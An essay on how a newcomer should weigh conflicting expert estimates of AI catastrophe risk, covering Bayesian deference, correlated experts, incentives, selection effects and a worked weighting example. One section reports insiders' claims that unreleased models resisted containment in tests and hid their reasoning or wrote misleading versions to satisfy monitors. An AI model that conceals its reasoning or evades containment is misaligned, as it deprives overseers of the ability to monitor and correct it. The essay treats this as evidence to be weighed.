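Suppose the newcomer starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and X is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. X's endorsement raises the newcomer to 50%. If Y is an equally good judge who worked separately, Y's agreement triples the odds again, raising the newcomer to 75%. If Y always agrees with X, Y's agreement is certain whether the claim is true or false, so the newcomer should stay at 50%. The same applies if Y agrees with X 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong.

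Y's agreement adds evidence for X's view only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman says this can happen if Y has separate evidence, or if Y starts from X's reasons and tests them against objections X never considered. If such checking makes Y agree 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, the ratio is 1.5, and a newcomer who gave X a 50% chance of being right should raise it to 60%. An outsider like Gowers, who works through other people's arguments instead of accepting them, is partly independent.

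A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. Goldman says he wouldn't expect a novice to favour creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

### Followers who choose well

David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* (2007) that agreement among followers can still be evidence. As Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, he objects that Goldman's calculation treats the leader's reliability as fixed, when a novice is usually unsure of it and the followers may know. For example, people who are bad at predicting the weather may be good at telling which forecasters to trust.

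Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive for climate change. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for their belief that humans are warming the planet, their agreement would be good evidence, because they know whom in their field to trust.

To see how much followers can add, suppose a yes-or-no question starts at fifty-fifty. The newcomer thinks X is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a crank, who is right half the time. X's answer then has a 70% chance of being right. Suppose X gains a follower who would accept 80% of good judges as a guide and 20% of cranks. The chance that X is a good judge rises to 80%, and the chance that X's answer is right rises to 82%. A second follower, who chose X separately, raises the chance that the answer is right to 88%. No number of followers can raise it above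 90%, because the most they can show is that X is a good judge. Two good judges who worked separately and agreed would be right about 99% of the time.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* adds that the useful evidence is the follower's favourable assessment of X. We would have learned just as much if the follower had checked X's reliability but never formed an opinion on the question.

So Coady's reply helps only if the followers can recognise a good judge of AI risk. Climate scientists can see whose measurements and models prove accurate. An AI engineer can see whether a colleague understands neural networks, but nobody gets feedback on forecasts of extinction. Followers may also choose a leader because many others already have, which economists call an information cascade, and then their choice adds no evidence either. A reasonable compromise is to give a little extra weight to a view that technically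 trained people have adopted after some thought, and almost none for its popularity on social media.

### Spotting a shared source

Experts who have never met can still duplicate one another if they use the same method. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and one person, Dawn, who uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the two answers are equally likely to be right. Everyone who uses the strut will give the same answer, so they count as one opinion.

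His test is whether we could have predicted the agreement. The newcomer can apply it to AI by guessing each person's estimate from their employer, teachers and favourite books before looking it up. The easier an estimate is to guess, the less information it adds. Skeptics who all reason that the world usually changes slowly share one argument, like the people who watch the strut, and so do worried researchers who all reason that more intelligent species displace less intelligent ones.

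Being predictable isn't always a fault, because accurate people tend to agree. Two people who are each right five times out of six will agree at least two thirds of the time. The newcomer should therefore ask whether two experts would be likely to make the same mistake.

Some very reliable people add no new information. In another of Barnett's examples, someone asks three friends a question and adopts the most popular answer. This person may be more accurate than any of the friends, but anyone who has already heard from all three learns nothing more from them. AI systems that read published expert estimates before making forecasts are partly in the same position as the person who asks friends.

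### The effective number of experts

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how much information is lost when experts make similar errors. Suppose *n* experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If each expert's error has a variance of σ², the error of their average has a variance of

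σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent experts would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation | 5 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
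| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The upper limit is 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, a petition with a thousand signatures contains less information than two independent opinions.

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu attribute such correlations to shared data, similar training and similar methods. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year, the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between forecasts, which also move together when everyone is right, so the correlation between errors could be lower.

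Nobody can measure the correlation for AI catastrophe, because that would take many similar questions with known answers. At a guessed value between 0.3 and 0.8, even a very large camp would count as between one and just over three independent people.

### Weighting groups before individuals

If all the experts on a list are equally accurate and equally correlated, the formula doesn't change their weights and only shows that their average is less certain than it looks. The weights change when some experts have more in common than others. The newcomer should first group people who are likely to be wrong together, then divide the weight between the groups, and then divide each group's share among its members. If the groups' errors are unrelated and everyone is equally accurate, each group's weight should be proportional to its effective number.

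In the earlier comparison between 655 AI researchers and 59 safety leaders, one vote each would give the researchers eleven times the influence. If the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5, both groups count as about two independent people and should have equal weight. If the researchers' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, because they work on more varied problems, while the safety leaders' correlation stays at 0.5, the researchers count as nearly ten people and should have about five times the safety leaders' weight.

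The newcomer can look for three kinds of link:

- *Employers.* Amodei and Hubinger both work at Anthropic and see much of the same internal evidence.
- *Texts.* Many worried researchers learned the arguments from Yudkowsky's essays or from people who had read them. On the other side, Shendruk's case against p(doom) relies on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, so the two articles are less than two separate objections.
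- *Teachers.* LeCun once worked as a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton. Since they now disagree so strongly, a shared past evidently doesn't make people copies of each other.

A reader can easily look for such links only among people they already distrust. The table below shows the effect of doing this when four more people who say 95% join the example panel, which then has five pessimists alongside experts A to D, whose estimates average 8.5%. In the table, discounting a group means giving it a correlation of 0.5.

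| Group discounted | Weight on the pessimists | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 57% |
| Pessimists only | 29% | 34% |
| A to D only | 76% | 74% |
| Both | 51% | 53% |

Someone who notices only that the pessimists have all read the same essays gets 34%, while someone who notices only that the optimists all trained in mainstream computer science gets 74%. Each could defend the discount they applied, but not their failure to check whether the other group's views also have a common source.

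### Who enters the field and which arguments get written down

Two groups can also end up with very different estimates without anyone persuading anyone. Imagine 100 students, half of whom put the risk at 20% and half at 1%, for an average of 10.5%. Of the worried students, 15 go into AI safety and five go to work building AI. Of the less worried students, one goes into safety and 15 build AI. If nobody changes their mind, the safety researchers average 19% and the builders 6%. A newcomer who asked only one of these groups would get an estimate well above or below the average for all the students.

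The forecaster Nuño Sempere was similarly uneasy about high estimates, and thought that putting the probability of an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes at 70% or 80% was probably a mistake. One reason was that a whole community had searched for arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had searched as hard for arguments that it isn't. He also noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, often came to believe the risk was higher, and he suspected social pressure.

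One reply was that social pressure outside these circles is stronger and works in the opposite direction. The idea of machines killing everyone sounds like science fiction, and people may need time and sympathetic colleagues to take it seriously. This would also explain why people's estimates rise after they move to the Bay Area, so the pattern fits both explanations.

The same critic thought that more effort may have gone into arguments against the danger, but that this effort was shallower, aimed at winning an office debate or filling a newspaper column. The critic also argued that unequal effort matters less in an old field. Suppose each side has ten good arguments to find and the worried side searches ten times as hard. Early on, the worried side might have found six of its arguments when the skeptics had found one. Once both sides had searched thirty times as much, the worried side would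 have found all ten and the skeptics nine or ten. It is hard to say how far the AI debate has got, because new AI systems keep giving both sides new things to argue about.

Another reader's comment shows how an argument can remain undeveloped. They thought that stories of AI takeover often skip practical obstacles, such as getting access to a laboratory, testing weapon designs and surviving attempts to cut the power. They admitted they hadn't read much on the subject, partly because what they had read hadn't impressed them. If most people with this objection stop reading at the same point, few will write a careful version for others to test.

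The critic also pointed out that people can examine the arguments for themselves, but a newcomer who could do that well wouldn't need to defer to anyone. A newcomer who can't can still treat the number of written arguments on each side as weak evidence, and look for people who entered the field with one view and left with another.

One commenter responded to these worries by deferring "at a discount". They found the arguments of people with high estimates fairly persuasive, then lowered the resulting estimate to about 5% because of concerns like Sempere's. They also saw a risk that people will start to exaggerate their estimates if listeners always discount them.

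A 5% reached in this way isn't an independent low estimate, because it would rise if the people with high estimates raised theirs. The commenter has also already allowed for selection, so a newcomer who discounts the 5% because of selection would correct for it twice.

### What the experts stand to gain

Goldman says a novice should trust an expert who has no reason to mislead more than one who does. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This difference need not be due to lying, because interests can also influence what sincere people notice and believe. Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious, since it makes agreement within the field less informative and is harder for an outsider to detect.

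With AI risk, nearly everyone has some interest, and many people have interests on both sides.

| Speaker | Possible gain from a high estimate | Possible gain from a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | The product seems powerful, and strict rules may keep out smaller rivals | Customers, regulators and courts are reassured |
| Safety researcher or campaigner | Attention, donations and a sense that the work matters | Credibility with people who find talk of extinction absurd |
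| Public skeptic | Little, apart from a story about changing sides | Attention as the calm voice in the debate |
| Employee who might resign | An audience and the respect of critics | Keeping a salary, shares and colleagues |

The table can't show which of these gains influences a particular person. A cynic could explain any estimate from an AI company as marketing, whether high or low. Because that explanation would fit any estimate, it isn't evidence about any of them.

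A better approach is to ask how likely the person would be to say the same thing if they didn't believe it. Suppose an executive would warn of catastrophe 60% of the time if worried and 30% of the time if not, since the warning also advertises the product. Hearing the warning should double the newcomer's odds that the executive is worried. Suppose an employee would resign with a public warning 5% of the time if worried and 0.1% of the time if not. The resignation should make the odds that this employee is worried 50 times as high. These percentages are invented, but a warning is generally better evidence of sincerity when the speaker has to give something up to make it. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to issue a warning, though the warning also reached an enormous audience.

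The resignation shows what the employee sincerely believes, but that belief may still be wrong, so the newcomer has to decide how much weight to give it. The public hears mostly from the few who leave and can infer almost nothing about the views of colleagues who stay, because on these figures 95% of worried employees stay too.

Interests are therefore a weak reason to give one camp more weight than the other, but they can help in choosing individuals within a camp. A low estimate from a safety researcher whose funding depends on the danger deserves some extra weight, as does a high estimate from someone whose income depends on selling AI. Hubinger's "over 10%" may be such a high estimate, though Anthropic also benefits from looking candid about risk.

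## Whether to trust the most pessimistic expert alone

There are serious arguments for trusting only the expert who gives the highest figure, E on the example panel, instead of weighing everyone's records, shared sources and interests. Underestimating a mortal danger would be worse than overestimating it, and the most pessimistic expert has often thought about the subject longest. People inside AI companies, who see systems that nobody else sees, are raising the alarm. Finally, the people who doubted AI progress were wrong.

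### The stakes

The first argument is that extinction would be incomparably worse than taking some unnecessary precautions, so an estimate that is too low could do far more harm than one that is too high. On this argument, the newcomer should adopt the highest estimate that a serious person defends.

The premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion rests on confusing what to believe with what to do. A family that doesn't expect a fire still buys fire insurance, because a fire would ruin them. The decision depends on the expected loss, which is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. A precaution that halves the probability is worth up to half the expected loss. The units in this table are arbitrary.

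| Credence | Size of the loss | Expected loss | Most worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 25 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |

Suppose someone with a 5% credence in catastrophe is willing to pay up to 2.5 to prevent a loss of 50. If they learn that the loss would be ten times as large, they should be willing to pay up to 25. Raising their credence to 50% instead would have the same effect, which may be why it feels like a way of taking the stakes seriously. But if they do both, they count the stakes twice and will pay up to 250 for prevention that is worth 25.

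Strong precautions can be justified even if catastrophe is unlikely. *The basic argument for AI safety* argues that a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive is enough to justify urgent research and spending on precautions. One reader objected that there was little evidence that such technology was near. Whether or not the objection is correct, it is the right kind, because it disputes the probability rather than the stakes.

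Adopting an extreme figure to be on the safe side can weaken the case for precautions. Suppose a safety measure halves the odds of catastrophe. It lowers the probability by 2.4 percentage points for someone who starts at 5%, and by 17 points for someone who starts at 50%. For someone who accepts Yampolskiy's 99.99%, the reduction is only 0.01 points, so that person has less reason to support the measure than someone at 5%.

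Overestimates cause other harms. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel lists neglect of other dangers, anxiety, and a reputation for cultishness that drives away people who might have helped. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that a decade of such warnings has mainly made the leading AI companies richer, because investors take the warnings as evidence that the technology is powerful. His claim is difficult to test, but it shows that a frightening estimate isn't necessarily the cautious one.

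Some philosophers reject such a clean split between belief and action, because they think moral or practical stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs. If you are fairly sure that a cake contains no nuts, you may be entitled to believe it when you eat a slice yourself, but not when you are about to serve one to a child with a severe allergy. Many people seem to think this way. In the three studies in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, participants demanded less evidence for morally beneficial beliefs than for morally risky ones, and sometimes recommended beliefs that the evidence didn't support. Weber (2024), in *An argument for moral evidentialism*, argues instead that we morally ought to believe only what our evidence suggests. Weber's reasoning is that we must not assert what our evidence doesn't suggest, and should not believe what we must not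 assert.

The newcomer doesn't need to settle this dispute. If high stakes raise the standard of evidence, they raise it for the outright belief that AI is safe, which someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% doesn't hold. The child's allergy is a reason to check the cake for nuts, but it doesn't make the cake more likely to contain them. Believing in near-certain doom can also do harm, for example by leading someone to give up their education, so that belief would also need stronger evidence. Only the strongest version of the view, on which a belief's good effects can themselves justify it, could support raising a credence beyond the evidence. Its defenders would have to show that the higher credence does more good than harm.

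### The person who has thought about it longest

Garfinkel accepts that Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else. A newcomer who adopts Yudkowsky's estimate for that reason must also assume that long thought makes estimates more accurate, and that the person who has thought longest is so far ahead that nobody else's view matters.

There is some evidence that experts who have thought more about AI risk are more worried about it. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 9% for extinction or severe disempowerment among researchers who had thought a lot about the question, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. Field found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of Field's respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems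 will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal.

These findings don't show whether the thinking or the worry came first. The most worried of Field's respondents also knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning, so neither group was better informed on every relevant subject. On another of Grace's questions, about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% both for researchers who had thought more and for those who had thought less.

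Even if thinking caused the whole difference between 5% and 9%, it would not bring anyone close to E's estimate. In log-odds, the difference is 0.63, about a tenth of the distance from 5% to 95%.

The second premise is weaker still, because other people have thought about AI risk for years and give far lower figures. Garfinkel's estimate is in the single digits, and the safety leaders' median is 25%. Garfinkel still thought that AI plausibly deserved more attention than any other threat to humanity's survival. He suggests giving a lot of weight to the average view of smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on the subject, but warns that they may lean towards high estimates. He adds that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him and has often worried about excessive deference.

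### What insiders reported in 2026

The argument from inside knowledge became much stronger in the autumn of 2026. Its premises are that AI companies' staff can study models the public has never seen, that these models have alarmed them, and that calmer outsiders would be alarmed too with the same access.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, without calling it fake. He also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. In a post in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express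 fear in private. Hubinger, besides giving his figure of over 10%, wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Fortune (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, also confirmed some of what Coxon had said.

Stronger reports followed in November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and that were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these models hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

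This is evidence that outsiders lacked, and anyone whose low estimate relied on the companies having their models under control should raise it. The size of the increase depends on how likely such reports would be if no catastrophe were coming. Suppose the newcomer's estimate was 10% beforehand. If the reports are three times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't, the estimate rises to 25%. To reach 95%, the odds would have to rise by a factor of 171. Even if such reports were certain to appear before a catastrophe, that would require them to appear no more than about 0.6% of the time when no catastrophe follows.

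That is hard to believe, because staff could also find new models uncontrollable in cases where the companies later fixed them or held them back. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first. An outsider can't tell who is right, but the disagreement is about what people will do next, and access to the models settles only part of it.

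Marcus makes a similar distinction. He thinks Coxon can testify to what people at the two companies believe, but sees less reason to assume those people know much about the world outside their technical field. Developers are the right people to ask whether a model can escape a test environment, but whether an escaped model could kill everyone also depends on subjects like war, where their access gives them no advantage. Marcus is a long-standing critic of the companies and has his own position to defend, but the distinction is still sound.

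The argument also leads to the wrong expert, because the highest estimates come from outsiders such as Yampolskiy, who works at a university, and Yudkowsky. A newcomer who trusts inside knowledge should look at insiders' figures, such as Hubinger's "over 10%" and Amodei's 25%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former insider who gives about 80%, comes closer to E, but he left OpenAI in 2024, before the models that alarmed Mills's sources existed.

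Many researchers outside AI companies were already worried. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites the 2024 round of Grace's survey, in which over half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. Alexander uses this result to rebut the theory that companies invented the danger as marketing. The result also suggests that much of the worry inside companies doesn't depend on secret evidence, so a newcomer who has already counted the academics' estimates should treat only part of the insiders' worry as new evidence.

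### The doubters' mistakes

The last argument is that skeptics expected slow progress and progress was fast, so their low risk estimates deserve no trust. The first two claims are correct. In 2023, the researchers in Grace's survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with an unreleased version of Claude.

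Such mistakes count against low estimates that depended on slow progress, but not against those from people who expected fast progress and still thought humans would probably keep control. Many of the researchers who got the mathematics so wrong were also worried about catastrophe. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

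The newcomer must also decide how to redistribute the skeptics' weight. Suppose A and B on the example panel had both bet on slow progress, and the newcomer drops them entirely. The average of C, D and E is 41.7%, with E getting a third of the weight. To reach E's 95%, the newcomer would have to drop C and D as well, and this argument doesn't show that either of them was wrong about anything.

### What happens when you pick the extreme

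Choosing the expert with the highest figure is also likely to overstate the risk if experts' errors are random. Suppose the best possible estimate is 10%, and experts miss it at random, with errors in log-odds that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two thirds of them will then give a figure between 2.4% and 33%. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the centre, which here means log-odds of −2.20 + 1.16 × 1.5 = −0.45, or 39%. With more experts to choose from, the highest estimate tends to be even further above 10%.

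| Number of experts | Most alarmed | Most reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 83% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 0.09% |

All the experts in this example are honest and equally competent. The most alarmed of a thousand says 93% only because somebody has to have the largest upward error. Someone who trusts only the most reassuring expert makes the same mistake in the other direction, and will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 100.

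The newcomer can also run the calculation backwards, starting from the highest estimate. If they know only that it was 95% and how many estimates there were, they would expect that figure from five estimates if the right answer was about 77%, from twenty if it was 54%, and from a thousand if it was 13%. A frightening number therefore means little unless the reader knows how many people a journalist could have quoted instead, and thousands of researchers have views on AI. Zeteo's article at least discloses its selection, since its headline describes its nine experts as "warning it could kill us all very soon".

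Readers can also pick the most pessimistic of one expert's statements. Alexander quotes Hinton's 2023 range as 10% to 50%, but in August 2026 Hinton said 10% to 20%. Anyone who cites the 50% today is using the top of an old range.

The size of the effect depends on the assumed spread of the experts' errors. On the example panel, the standard deviation of the log-odds is about 2.9. If errors were that large, the most alarmed of five experts would typically say 76% when the right answer was 10%. The effect would be smaller if the panel's spread came partly from real differences in knowledge. If the best-informed people gave the most extreme forecasts, as in the election-count model, it could even be right to lean towards the extremes, but that model fits this debate poorly.

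### When an outlier deserves more weight

Sometimes the person at the edge of the range does know better, and a novice can look for signs of it.

One reason to trust the most pessimistic expert alone would be that the expert might have private evidence. The novice can ask what the expert has seen that others haven't, and whether colleagues with the same access describe the same thing. An estimate that depends on new evidence should also have changed when the evidence arrived. Yampolskiy's estimate was already 99.999999% in 2024, so the models of 2026 can't be the reason for it.

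Another is a record of being right early about the same kind of question, which here means questions about danger and control rather than the speed of progress. Old statements about control are easier to check than they used to be. In Field's survey, 35% of the experts agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, while the safety researchers disagreed strongly. If Mills's sources are right about how hard the new models are to contain, that supports the safety researchers. A novice could search for dated predictions of this kind, including failed ones, and note how confident each author was. But a correct warning counts in favor of everyone who gave it, including people who put the risk of catastrophe at 10%.

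The third sign is that other experts move towards the outlier's view over time. Ngo thought this was the best evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano is a recent example. Chivers describes him as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, but in September Christiano warned of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His change of view is informative because he had publicly held a milder one and could have kept defending it.

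A novice can notice such movement by comparing dated statements by the same people, since a growing number of warnings doesn't necessarily mean that experts have changed their minds. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* describes the events of September as a cascade in which people finally admitted what they already thought. In that case, the public heard more alarm although few experts had changed their minds. Expert opinion can also move in more than one direction at once. According to Garfinkel, by 2022 many people in the field had come to take AI risk seriously while losing faith in the sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky's early arguments relied on.

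It also matters whether experts who move towards E stop or keep going. If they go from 1% to 10% and stay there, they have considered E's arguments and declined to go further. If their estimates keep rising year after year, they are probably reacting too slowly, and a newcomer who can see the pattern should adopt a higher estimate than theirs. Among AI researchers, the median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome didn't rise between 2016 and 2023.

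### The weight that deference would need

Deferring to E alone means giving the other four experts no weight. Even a newcomer who averages the estimates and ends up at 90% is giving E about 65 times the weight of each other expert, as calculated earlier. Suppose each good reason to favour E doubles E's weight relative to each of the others.

| Number of doublings | Weight on E | Average of the panel |
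|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 26% |
| 1 | 33% | 37% |
| 2 | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 67% | 66% |
| 6 | 94% | 90% |

The stakes are no reason to double the pessimist's weight even once, because they are a reason to act and not evidence about what will happen. Long thought about the problem might justify part of one doubling. The insiders' warnings and the doubters' mistakes are better evidence, but they mostly favour a broad group of worried experts, few of whom put the chance of catastrophe near 95%. An outlier with private evidence, a good record on questions of control and a stream of converts might earn three doublings, or fewer if the same evidence explains both the record and the converts. Three doublings would raise the panel's combined estimate to 66% at most, with a third of the weight still on the people who disagree.

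## A worked example: how far a frightened newcomer should move

Suppose a newcomer has read a single book about AI, found no flaw in its argument, and now puts the chance that AI will end humanity this century at 95%, the same figure the book's author gives. (This author is imaginary, but Yudkowsky's estimate is about as high.) The newcomer knows of no other estimate, so the author's estimate gets all the weight.

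One persuasive person can move a newcomer quickly. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave a 13-minute talk and then took questions from a moderator and the audience for about 48 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered theirs. The average increase among these 15 was 12 percentage points, and their confidence rose more than any other group's. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. The groups are small, and some people may have given the answer they thought the room expected. Still, if an hour with one speaker can make newcomers more worried and more certain, the newcomer's certainty is poor evidence for the 95%.

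### Four sources and three events

The newcomer adds three other sources to the author, choosing them before looking at their figures.

| Source | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's expert panel | 5% | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | 12% | much the same |
| AI safety leaders | 25% | human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |
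| The author | 95% | human extinction this century, if nobody stops the race to build superintelligence |

These events differ, so an average of the four figures isn't the probability of any one of them. If an AI-designed plague killed a fifth of humanity and the rest recovered, that would count for LEAP and AIRO but not for the safety leaders or the author. A takeover that killed nobody would count only for the safety leaders. Some of those leaders didn't consider it disempowerment if AI systems were in charge but human values still shaped what happened. The average is at best a rough probability of something about as bad as these outcomes.

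The newcomer can test how much the mismatch matters by converting the figures to the safety leaders' question. If only half of the mass-death catastrophes ended in extinction or disempowerment, and no other events did, LEAP's and AIRO's figures would fall to 2.5% and 6%. If all of them ended that way, and takeovers without mass deaths were as likely as the mass-death catastrophes, the original figures would double to 10% and 24%. Nobody knows which conversion is closer, so the newcomer should try both.

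The author's 95% applies only if governments don't stop the race. If the newcomer thinks there is a 20% chance that they will, and that the danger would then be close to zero, the 95% becomes 76%.

### The result at each weight

Suppose the author gets a weight of 0.1 and the other three sources get 0.3 each. Averaging the probabilities gives

0.1 × 95% + 0.3 × (5% + 12% + 25%) = 9.5% + 12.6% = 22.1%.

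To average the odds, the newcomer does the same with the log-odds:

0.1 × 2.94 + 0.3 × (−2.94 − 1.99 − 1.10) = −1.52.

This corresponds to odds of 0.22, or a probability of 18%. The table gives the results for other weights, with the remaining weight always split equally among the other three sources.

| Author's weight | Averaging probabilities | Averaging odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the starting point) | 95% | 95% |
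| 1/2 | 55% | 61% |
| 1/4 | 34% | 32% |
| 1/10 | 22% | 18% |
| 1/50 | 16% | 13% |
| 0 | 14% | 12% |

Most of the fall comes from including other people's estimates. Reducing the author's weight from 1 to 1/4 lowers the result by about 60 percentage points, and removing the author entirely lowers it by only another 20. When the author's weight is 1/4 or less, the choice of rule changes the result by at most about four points, because none of these four figures is extremely close to 0% or 100%.

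### Choosing the author's weight

A weight of 1/4 treats the author as the equal of each of the three groups. That is generous to one person, but it isn't absurd, because even a large group may contain only about two people's worth of independent opinion. If each group counts as two people and the author as one, the author's weight is 1/7, and the results are 26% and 21%.

A weight of 1/10 might suit an author who has thought about the problem for decades and represents a serious minority well. About 15% of the safety leaders gave estimates of 70% or more, and the share among AI experts in general is probably lower.

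A good track record could raise the weight. If the author had predicted events twice as well as the other sources, a weight of 1/10 would become 2/11, and the average of the probabilities would rise from 22% to 29%. An exceptional outlier might earn three doublings, which would raise the weight to 8/17 and the average to 52%. From a starting weight of 1/10, that is about as high as the newcomer could go without making an unjustified exception for the author.

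Someone who agrees with Garfinkel that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than other people who have thought hard about AI risk might treat the author as one of a few dozen specialists, which supports a weight of about 1/50. A weight of zero, which doesn't imply that the author is wrong, makes sense if the author's arguments have already reached the newcomer through the safety leaders, many of whom know those arguments well.

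A weight of one tenth is reasonable for a newcomer who has no special information about the author's record. Neither the stakes nor the quality of the book's prose should change that weight.

### Changing the other inputs

The newcomer should also see what happens when the other sources change. In this table, the author gets the weight shown at the top of each column, and the other sources split the rest equally.

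| Change | Probabilities, author 1/10 | Odds, author 1/10 | Probabilities, author 1/4 | Odds, author 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 18% | 34% | 32% |
| Drop the safety leaders | 17% | 13% | 30% | 25% |
| Drop the AI forecasters | 23% | 18% | 35% | 31% |
| Add a sceptic at 0.1% | 19% | 7% | 32% | 16% |
| Author says 99.9% | 23% | 25% | 35% | 55% |
| Halve LEAP's and AIRO's figures | 20% | 12% | 32% | 24% |
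| Double LEAP's and AIRO's figures | 27% | 26% | 39% | 41% |

The AI forecasters hardly affect the result, because their 12% is close to what the other sources produce. A newcomer who distrusts machines can therefore leave them out. Removing the safety leaders has a larger effect, lowering the result by about five percentage points when the author has a tenth of the weight.

The sceptic's 0.1% is close to the median among the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. Adding it lowers the average of the probabilities by about three points but cuts the average of the odds from 18% to 7%. The cut is partly due to weighting, since the sceptic is one of four sources sharing nine tenths of the weight and so gets more than twice the author's share. If the sceptic and the author are both individuals with no special claim to extra weight, each should get a tenth. The average of the probabilities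 is then 21%, and the average of the odds is 12%.

Unless the author's weight stays fixed, dropping another high estimate can raise the average. Suppose the newcomer weights all four sources equally, then drops the safety leaders, whose estimate is the second highest, and weights the remaining three equally. The average probability rises from 34% to 37%, because the author's estimate, which is the highest, now counts for a third instead of a quarter. A newcomer who removes a source should therefore decide how to redistribute its weight.

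### A range, and reasons to revise it

With a weight of 1/10 or 1/4, the results range from 7% to 55%, mostly between 12% and 35%. The newcomer could reasonably adopt a range of 10% to 35%, and use 20% for any decision that requires a single number. Moving from 95% to 20% cuts the odds of disaster by a factor of 76, from 19:1 to 1:4.

To stay at 90%, the newcomer would have to give the author 94% of the weight when averaging probabilities, or 85% when averaging odds. Reaching a negligible figure requires almost as lopsided a weighting. If the newcomer kept only LEAP and the sceptic and weighted them equally, averaging the odds would give 0.7%, and averaging the probabilities would give 2.6%. A very low estimate may still be correct, but the newcomer can't get one from these sources without discarding most of them.

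New survey results are a good reason to update the range, though they will usually change it only a little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, LEAP's experts gave an estimate of 10% for a world with rapid AI progress. If they came to expect such a world, and their overall estimate rose from 5% to 10%, the newcomer's average of the probabilities, with a tenth of the weight on the author, would rise from 22% to 24%.

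Faster progress than expected is a reason for a somewhat larger change. The Forecasting Research Institute gave AIRO's models a scenario in which, six months later, the best AI system had a capability score at the top quarter of their predicted range. Their estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. If the newcomer's odds for 2100 rose by the same factor, which may be too much for such a distant date, 20% would become 26%.

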